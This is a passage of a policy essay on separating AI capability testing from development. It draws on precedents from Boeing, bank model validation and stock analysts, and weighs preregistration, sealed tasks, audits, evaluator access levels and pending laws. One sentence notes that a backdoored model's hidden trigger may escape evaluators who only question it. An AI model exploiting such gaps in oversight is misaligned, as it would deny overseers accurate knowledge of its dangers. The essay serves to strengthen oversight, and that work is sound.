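The US House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found that they hadn't told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

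In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to assess it independently. Outside AI evaluators have neither published safety standards nor the legal power to refuse approval. The FAA had both, but they were of little use against a danger it didn't know about, and it approved the aircraft.

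Conflict of interest explains only part of the failure. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and its assumption about how fast pilots would react was wrong. Independent engineers might have made the same mistake, but they would have had less reason to keep quiet about a test that contradicted the assumption.

Congress responded in December 2020 by keeping delegation but changing who controlled these employees. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects. The law also bans managers from interfering with the employees' work for the agency and protects the employees' right to contact it directly. Keeping delegation was probably the realistic choice, because nobody outside Boeing knew its aircraft as well as its own engineers did.

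AI developers, too, usually know their own models best, so the Boeing case supports letting their employees do technical work on a safety test, provided that they can report bad news to someone outside their management chain. It also suggests regularly asking those employees whether they feel pressured. Boeing's survey gave a clear warning two years before the first crash, but a survey helps only if someone outside management sees the answers.

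### Bank models and effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. A low estimate can make a business line look safer and allow it to lend more, so the people who build or use a model may prefer one that is too optimistic.

For 15 years, the main US guidance on this problem was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. It called for validation mostly by people who hadn't built the model, didn't use it and had no stake in whether it passed. US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

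The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough technical knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, good practice is to tell the people affected about its limitations and consider restricting its use.

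The new guidance is looser about organisation, however. It makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", although it still mentions conflicts between the reporting lines of developers and validators. Rigour does matter, because a separate department that approves everything is worthless. But outsiders can't easily observe rigour, and a bank can more easily call a review rigorous than pretend that two teams have different managers.

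The guidance also has limits as a precedent for AI. Banks don't have to follow it, and failing to do so "will not result in supervisory criticism" on its own, though regulators can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe. It is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In April, the regulators planned to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

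The Federal Reserve's advice is based on supervisory experience and industry comments, not on an experiment like Gujarat's, so it is better evidence of what experienced regulators consider good practice than of how much effective challenge reduces errors. Bank validators can also compare a model's forecasts with the losses that followed, an advantage that AI testers lack.

The definition is still useful for AI because it requires independence as well as expertise and standing. METR has independence and expertise but can't delay a release, while a chief executive can delay one but has a stake in the company. By the banking definition, neither could provide effective challenge alone.

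### Stock analysts after the 2003 settlement

During the technology boom of the late 1990s, large banks advised companies on selling shares while the banks' own analysts told investors which shares to buy. Some banks let investment bankers evaluate the analysts and influence their pay. Bankers also implied to potential clients that they could expect favourable research. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a study that found analysts at banks and brokers at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell recommendation.

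Ten firms settled with regulators in 2003, and two more followed in 2004 on much the same terms. They paid more than $1.4 billion in total. They also had to physically separate analysts from bankers, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue or bankers' opinions, and keep analysts out of efforts to win banking business. Similar rules, less strict in some respects, applied to the rest of the industry.

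By June 2003, the ratio of buy to sell recommendations had fallen to 3 to 1. The settlement can't explain most of that fall, because regulators reached it only in April, after share prices had collapsed. A better test of the settlement is whether analysts still rated their own bank's clients more favourably than other analysts covering the same shares did. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) reports that, before the settlement, this bias existed both at the 12 banks that settled and at other banks. Afterwards, it fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks but remained strong at the others.

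Larocque concludes that the investigation and punishment gave the 12 banks more reason to avoid bias, and that the industry-wide rules did little at the large banks that hadn't settled. The 12 banks also had stricter terms and an independent monitor, so punishment may not fully explain the drop in their bias. The remaining bias came mainly from analysts hired before the settlement. New hires showed none, and the bias had disappeared by the end of the study in 2009. This suggests that hiring, training or culture mattered as well as the formal barrier.

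It is less clear that the research became more useful. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that banking ties no longer made analysts more likely to issue optimistic ratings, although analysts with those ties were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. It also found that recommendations as a whole had become less informative, perhaps partly because many firms had replaced five rating levels with three. The other studies in GAO's review disagreed on whether recommendations had become more informative or forecasts more accurate. One money manager told GAO that research was now more independent but not necessarily better.

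Research also became scarcer, but it is hard to know how much of this was due to the settlement. In *Time to Move On*, Cook mentions a 2022 study by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which found that analysts were covering fewer companies, especially small ones. Cook attributes the decline to several factors. The settlement did add work, because each of the 12 banks had to set up a committee to review changes in recommendations before publication, which created friction for analysts (Piorkowski, 2024).

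In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, partly because a 2015 industry rule covered the same conflicts, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A court approved the change. Cook, who heads the industry body that wrote the rule, supports the decision. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to dropping the requirement that a chaperone be present whenever analysts and bankers communicated.

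Cook points out that in 2014 analysts at several of the settling banks broke industry rules by helping their banks compete for a company's share offering, so the restrictions hadn't prevented misconduct. Under the newer rule, bankers still can't supervise analysts, influence their pay or review their draft reports. But if the evidence from 2003 to 2009 is a guide, a rule for the whole industry may work less well than terms imposed on firms that regulators have just punished.

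Analysts had a financial interest in their bank's success even when a strict barrier separated them from its investment bankers. Their pay could depend on the whole firm's profits, much of which might come from investment banking. AI testers who own shares in their employer have the same kind of interest.

A full barrier would probably also do more harm in AI than in finance, because testers need the capability team's help with elicitation more than analysts need a banker's help to value a company. The 2003 rules on pay and supervision therefore suit AI testing better than physical separation and restrictions on talking do.

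### Where the comparisons break down

Gujarat's auditors and rechecking staff measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same standard equipment, so it was reasonable to trust the recheck when they disagreed. AI testers have no comparable standard method, and a recheck in the company's own harness would repeat any failure to draw out the model's full capabilities. Bonuses for accuracy are even riskier, because an evaluator whose pay depends on matching a second team's score has an incentive to copy that team's methods, including its mistakes.

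Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, and they specialise, so a lottery might send biologists to assess a hacking test. Even in a small field, though, a company shouldn't be able to replace an evaluator because it disliked the last result.

Publishing exactly how a model broke into a browser might endanger people, unlike publishing the amount of dust from a chimney. That risk is a good reason to withhold a method from the public, but a poor reason to withhold it from every independent person who could check it. Banks also keep their models secret, yet their validators and government supervisors can still examine them.

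Disclosing a conflict of interest protects people less when the conflict affects an AI company's safety scores than when it affects stock analysts' opinions. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, found that share prices reacted as if investors discounted analysts' opinions because of their conflicts, even during the late-1990s stock boom. Investors could do this because they could compare many analysts and decide not to buy. Someone who distrusts an AI company's safety score usually has no second score to compare it with, and would still be exposed to any danger from the model if the company released it.

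## Proposals for separating measurement from development

The table lists nine ways to keep people from controlling a gating metric they stand to gain from, ordered from lightest to strongest. An AI company could write down its test plan next week without hiring anyone or changing who reports to whom, but letting a public body choose and pay its testers would take far longer and probably need a new law. The middle column shows which job would move to someone else: writing the test, running it, interpreting the score, reviewing the result or deciding on release.

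| Measure | Job that changes hands | Main fault it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans and cut-offs fixed before testing | None, but the people who run and interpret the test have less discretion | Reporting only the convenient run, or moving the cut-off afterwards |
| Disclosure of who wrote and ran each test | None | Overlaps that outsiders can't see |
| Tasks hidden from capability staff | Writing | Training towards the test |
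| Second team with its own harness | Part of running | Elicitation shortfall |
| Reporting line to the board, with protected pay and budget | Control over the people who run and interpret the test | Pressure from managers who want to launch |
| Internal audit | Reviewing | Omissions in the testers' reports |
| Outside evaluators with guaranteed access | Part of running and reviewing | Blind spots that the whole company shares |
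| Evaluators assigned and paid through a common fund | The choice of outside evaluator | Shopping for a lenient one |
| Government testing | Running and interpreting, and in some proposals deciding | A company clearing its own model |

### Fixed plans and named testers

The Frontier Model Forum suggests preregistration, in which a team writes down its test plan in advance. If the plan requires the team to report every run, it stops the team from running a test five times and passing on only the lowest score. Writing the plan takes a little staff time, and a plan that turns out to be wrong causes some embarrassment.

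A plan can also lock in weak elicitation. If the plan for the hypothetical hacking test allows one attempt and one hour per task, an honest team following it will still report 17 out of 40. The plan therefore needs a rule for when to stop elicitation, such as doubling the time limit until a doubling adds fewer than two solved tasks. It should also specify what happens if the result is too close to the cut-off to be conclusive.

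Companies already do parts of this. OpenAI, for example, fixes performance levels in advance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) has more detailed rules on elicitation. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to drawing out a model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and to testing it with the kind of tools customers will probably use. A one-hour test limit would be hard to defend if the company planned to sell the model for day-long tasks. But the Code's testing rules don't require a company to share its plan with anyone else beforehand, even though leaving a dated copy with a board committee or an outside evaluator would take almost no effort.

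Companies could also disclose, with little effort, who produced each gating metric. They could state which team wrote the tasks, which team ran them, who manages those teams and whether any testers helped train the model. They could name teams instead of people to protect staff from harassment. Readers would then know which scores to treat with more suspicion. Companies seldom publish this information, perhaps because naming a capability team would look bad even where the arrangement made sense.

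### Hidden tasks and a second team

If capability staff never see the test tasks, they can't train a model on them, even by accident. Someone else has to write the tasks, and the company has to keep them out of the training data. The Code suggests respecting canary strings, unique markers that test writers put in their material so developers can find it and filter it out. The tasks also pass through the company's servers whenever the model attempts them, so the capability team shouldn't have access to logs of those attempts either.

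A common objection is that testers who work in isolation lose the builders' knowledge of how to get the best from a model. The company can avoid much of that loss by splitting the tasks. Capability staff might use ten practice tasks to build a strong harness, which the testers then use on 40 sealed tasks. If the model does far better on the practice tasks than on sealed tasks of similar difficulty, somebody may have trained it towards the practice tasks. The main extra work is writing and checking more tasks. Epoch's withheld FrontierMath problems turned out to contain many errors, so a few outsiders should review the sealed set.

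To address a weak harness, which hidden tasks don't fix, the company could set up a second team with its own harness and pay it a bonus for beating the first team's score. Rewarding high scores is safer than rewarding low ones because a referee can check a successful break-in by replaying it. The bonus would give the second team a reason to hide its best methods from the first, so the company should make both teams share their methods after each round.

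The referee's rules strongly affect how often the gate gives the wrong result. The earlier model has a true score of 62, against a gate at 60, and is measured with a random error of 3 points. If both teams elicit it fully and either can stop it, they wrongly clear it about 6% of the time. If the company accepts a stop only when a third full run also scores 60 or more, that chance rises to 30%. For a harmless model with a true score of 58, the same rule cuts the chance of a wrong stop from 44% to 11%. The extra run makes a dangerous release nearly five times as likely, though an executive could present it as simple rigour. Replaying the successful attempts instead should do less harm, because an exploit that worked once will usually work again.

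A second team needs computing power and people skilled at elicitation, and the capability team will want both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that a company's own staff can do this kind of open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the main assessment team. The published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't describe a bonus for finding higher scores.

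### A reporting line outside research

Under the Code, executives who run research or products remain responsible for managing the risks they create. At least one other executive, who "must not also be responsible" for research or products, monitors that work and conducts the risk assessments. A board committee or another independent body oversees both. A company that fully follows this arrangement can presume that it has met this part of the Code, though it may be able to comply in other ways. Small and medium-sized companies have lighter duties.

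This doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's July memo, which put one vice president in charge of both research and safety. The two are compatible if an executive outside research is responsible for the assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't specify who is responsible, so outsiders can't tell whether that is the case.

A direct line to the board lets testers raise complaints, but their own managers can still deny them resources. The Code makes the board responsible for ensuring that risk staff have enough people, money, information and computing power. A company could go further by reserving a computing budget at the start of the year for elicitation, because that budget is easy to cut when a launch is running late. The board could also set the pay of the head of testing and require its own consent for their dismissal.

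Testers' shares in the company are harder to deal with. A company could pay testers more in cash and less in stock, but their pay would look poor next to their colleagues' when the share price is rising fast. Shares that testers can't sell for several years would at least make them care less about this quarter's launch.

Capability engineers could join the testing team for a few months at a time, as long as the head of testing decided their bonus for that period. They shouldn't assess a model they have just helped build.

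### Internal audit

Even when testers report to the board, the board still relies on reports that the testers write. In a bank or a listed company, internal auditors check such reports. They work for the company, but their head, usually called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board and can in principle see any record and question anyone. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at an AI developer.

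Audits can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. A model-level audit checks, for example, whether the tests for dangerous abilities are valid. It gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release and goes out of date fastest. A system-level audit checks whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work in practice. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and whether warnings reach the board. It is the cheapest kind and stays valid longest, but a company can pass it while its technical controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it had left known security flaws unpatched.

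In the hypothetical hacking test, governance auditors would confirm that the score of 17 reached the right committee, but probably only model-level auditors would question the one-hour limit.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audits. Employees know the company well and can work without taking secrets outside it, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, has to be given sensitive material and may hope to sell the company consulting services too. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive plans the work and brings in specialists for particular audits. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as Monzo, a British bank, did when it went from using an outside provider for all its internal audits in 2018 to doing most of them in-house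 by 2024.

Combining company auditors with outside specialists protects secrets well because the company can reserve the most sensitive material for its own auditors. But an employee then decides what the specialists see. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage as a model. METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, not on the underlying evidence. This helps security but leaves the outside reviewers dependent on the company's honesty.

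Audit frequency is another compromise. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major AI releases, so an annual audit would miss two or three of them. Quarterly audits would catch more but would take time from the safety staff who run the tests. After an incident or a surprising result, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

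Another proposal is to use software that collects evidence continuously, which suits gating metrics particularly well. An automatic record of every run, including discarded ones, would expose a team that ran a test five times and reported only one score. The software would be expensive and would gather a lot of sensitive data, and someone would have to audit it too.

Auditors also need the right information. Organisation charts and written policies pose little security risk, but they show only what the company intends to do. Model weights, the numbers that make up the model, are the most dangerous to share. Interviews and incident records pose an intermediate risk, and auditors often need them to find a conflict of interest. If the company withholds technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state that they can give only limited assurance.

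The proposal is a carefully reasoned application of professional standards to a new industry, but nobody has tested it at an AI company. Its ratings of cost and independence are the researchers' judgements. In December 2025 they found little evidence that AI developers' checks extended to company-wide governance. The Code recommends an internal audit function "or equivalent", which gives signatories some reason to create one. Internal auditors are still employees, though, and may own shares like their colleagues.

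### How much access outsiders need

Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for their careers, but they can't find much if it gives them only a week and a chat interface. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

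| | AL1, "black-box" | AL2, "grey-box" | AL3, "white-box" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Ask questions and read its reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch off filters | Train it further; see the probabilities it gives to possible words | See and change its internal activity |
| Information | Instructions built into the product; risky topics in the training data; the company's statements about its own results; details of safeguards | How the company ran its tests; settings of the finished product | Full internal test reports; detailed contents of the training data |
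| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Results that will decide a release |

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering a dangerous question correctly. An evaluator who asks ten times will get no correct answer about 82% of the time and may conclude that the model doesn't know. An attacker who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one correct answer. With AL2, the evaluator can see the model's probabilities and will notice the 2% straight away. Checking probabilities works well for short answers but much less well for a day-long hacking attempt with thousands of steps.

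Giving outside evaluators more access to a model increases the risk of leaks and misuse. A skilled outsider can use the model's output probabilities to work out parts of its design, and white-box access might reveal some of its weights. An evaluator could misuse a version without safety training, or unintentionally carry one lab's ideas to another.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, recording what evaluators do and giving them accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues think such safeguards can probably deal with the security problems, though the safeguards take staff time. But a company that records everything its evaluators do can learn their methods and secret tasks, which can make the evaluation less independent. The Code addresses part of this problem. It bars signatories from undermining an external evaluation by storing or analysing the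 test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

The different kinds of access depend on one another. An evaluator with only a week won't have time to read the full internal reports. Seeing the model's probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, because the evaluator needs fewer runs to get a reliable estimate. But extra time or information can't always replace access to the model's internals. Some models contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave, and evaluators may never find it just by asking the model questions.

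In 2025, outside evaluators had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 access "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet used white-box methods on a model with secret weights. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models may now come close to that.

The access levels don't measure an evaluator's independence. A contractor with AL3 access could still lose its biggest customer by writing a harsh report. Access also isn't guaranteed if the company can withdraw it when it dislikes the findings.

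### What the law requires

A law can require a company to disclose how it tested a model or to let an independent party test it. American state laws so far rely mostly on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require them to use any, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. In the framework it wrote partly to meet this law, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

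New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both laws define the "large" developers they cover partly by revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Neither law requires a company to separate its testers from its capability team.

Disclosure laws can still affect how a company tests. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lawyer might reasonably worry about publishing a score of "17 of 40" without mentioning that the model had only one attempt at each task. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of a delayed launch, but a finding that the company had misled the public would do more damage than the fine.

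The EU's Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They should get enough access, information, computing power and time, and the Code gives 20 working days as suitable for most tests. The Code does not require evaluators to use their own test harness.

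A company can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that the company can already treat as safe. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause severe harm, and the new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially add to the risk. The company's own scores therefore help determine whether outsiders test the model. If the older model scored 60 and the new one would score 64 with full elicitation, a harness that lowers the new model's score by 4 points would make the two look equal. Under the Code, companies should allow a wide enough safety margin for errors like this, but the company has to estimate how wide that is.

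The other exception applies when the company searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface proposed allowing an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. The Code mentions a public call of the same length, 20 working days, but only as an example of a reasonable search. A company that doesn't want outside evaluators could also set its security requirements so high that nobody qualifies.

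The Code is weaker on public disclosure. Companies give fuller reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. European readers may therefore not learn what outside testers found, even if they know that the testing took place. In California, readers may learn that a model had no outside testing.

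### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require independent evaluation of AI labs but let each lab choose its evaluator, according to Politico reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each lab periodically. Labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

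The duty to report to the government would improve on contracts that let a company control what its evaluators publish. The payment rule is weaker because an evaluator with a fixed fee can still lose the next contract, and that risk was enough to corrupt the factory audits in Gujarat.

A common fund would remove that pressure. Developers would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to their spending on training, and an independent body would assign evaluators to models and pay them from the fund. A developer could object to an evaluator who also worked for a competitor, but it couldn't pick the replacement. The body would have to choose among evaluators who understood the risk in question, rather than draw lots as Gujarat did.

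No AI developer works under a system like this. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the field's unsolved problems. The fund would also add bureaucracy, and a body that always assigned the same three organisations would give them little reason to improve.

The shortage of qualified people is a serious objection, but a rough estimate suggests that it could be overcome. If five labs each released a major model every 110 days, there would be about 17 releases a year. If six people spent a month testing each release for one type of risk, that would come to about 102 months of work a year, or eight or nine full-time staff. The Code lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Covering all four would take about 34 people, roughly as many as METR employs. Building new tests as well might double or triple that number.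 Those people would be hard to find this year, but probably not in three years if evaluators could count on steady work. Similarly, interface argues that a firm legal requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market.

States have started to set standards for evaluators. California's SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. OpenAI announced its support for both bills in September, after they had passed the legislature but before the governor had decided on them (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It also backed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, though it would prefer national rules for technical assessments. Standards like these can exclude incompetent evaluators, but if companies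 can choose freely from the approved list, the most lenient evaluator will have an advantage, much as lenient credit rating agencies did.

### Government testing

A government can pay testers from taxes, give them a legal right to enter labs and, in principle, stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, but by agreement with the companies. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts.

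In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent the Senate a letter calling for mandatory, independent audits and for the government, not AI companies, to set the safety standards. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the news site Transformer, Congress had three major proposals before it early that month, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

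The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four other members from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, Transformer reports, so a regulator could evaluate a model without a fixed standard for it to meet.

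Transformer reports that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could do much of what METR's team does at Anthropic, but a company presumably couldn't end their access after a bad report. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when major models appear every few months.

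Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. The outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

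Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The final decision would move outside the company, and a weak or unfinished test would no longer lead to a launch by default.

Other drafts would give companies more protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model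 than it is now. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". The word "imminent" would matter a great deal, because a test can show that a model can cause a disaster without showing that anyone is about to use it for one.

A power to block releases has little effect without enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the force of a proposal for federal testing would depend on the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. The estimate of 34 people also favours government testing, though a government would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them.

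A delay of twenty working days is about a quarter of a 110-day release cycle, and a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. Waiting can also make people less safe. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's argument that defenders have a limited period to fix their systems with the best models before attackers get something similar. Governments could reduce these harms by starting tests during training and letting vetted defenders use a model while testing continues. A fixed deadline would help companies plan, but the testing period should start only when the evaluators have full access. Otherwise a company could hand over the model late and leave too little time to test it.

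Government evaluators can also lose their independence. Staff who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its employees do. Short postings and cooling-off periods would help, but they would also make it harder to recruit people who know the field. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead called for Congress's audit office to report each year on whether AI auditors were staying independent of the industry.

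A government may also have reasons to want a particular score. It might want a powerful model for its armed forces, or fear that a delay would help China. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company could reasonably worry that officials would be stricter with a firm that had refused them something. A government that tests models therefore needs some of the same protections as a company: cut-offs fixed in advance, testers whose managers don't buy or promote the models, and someone outside the agency who can see the results.
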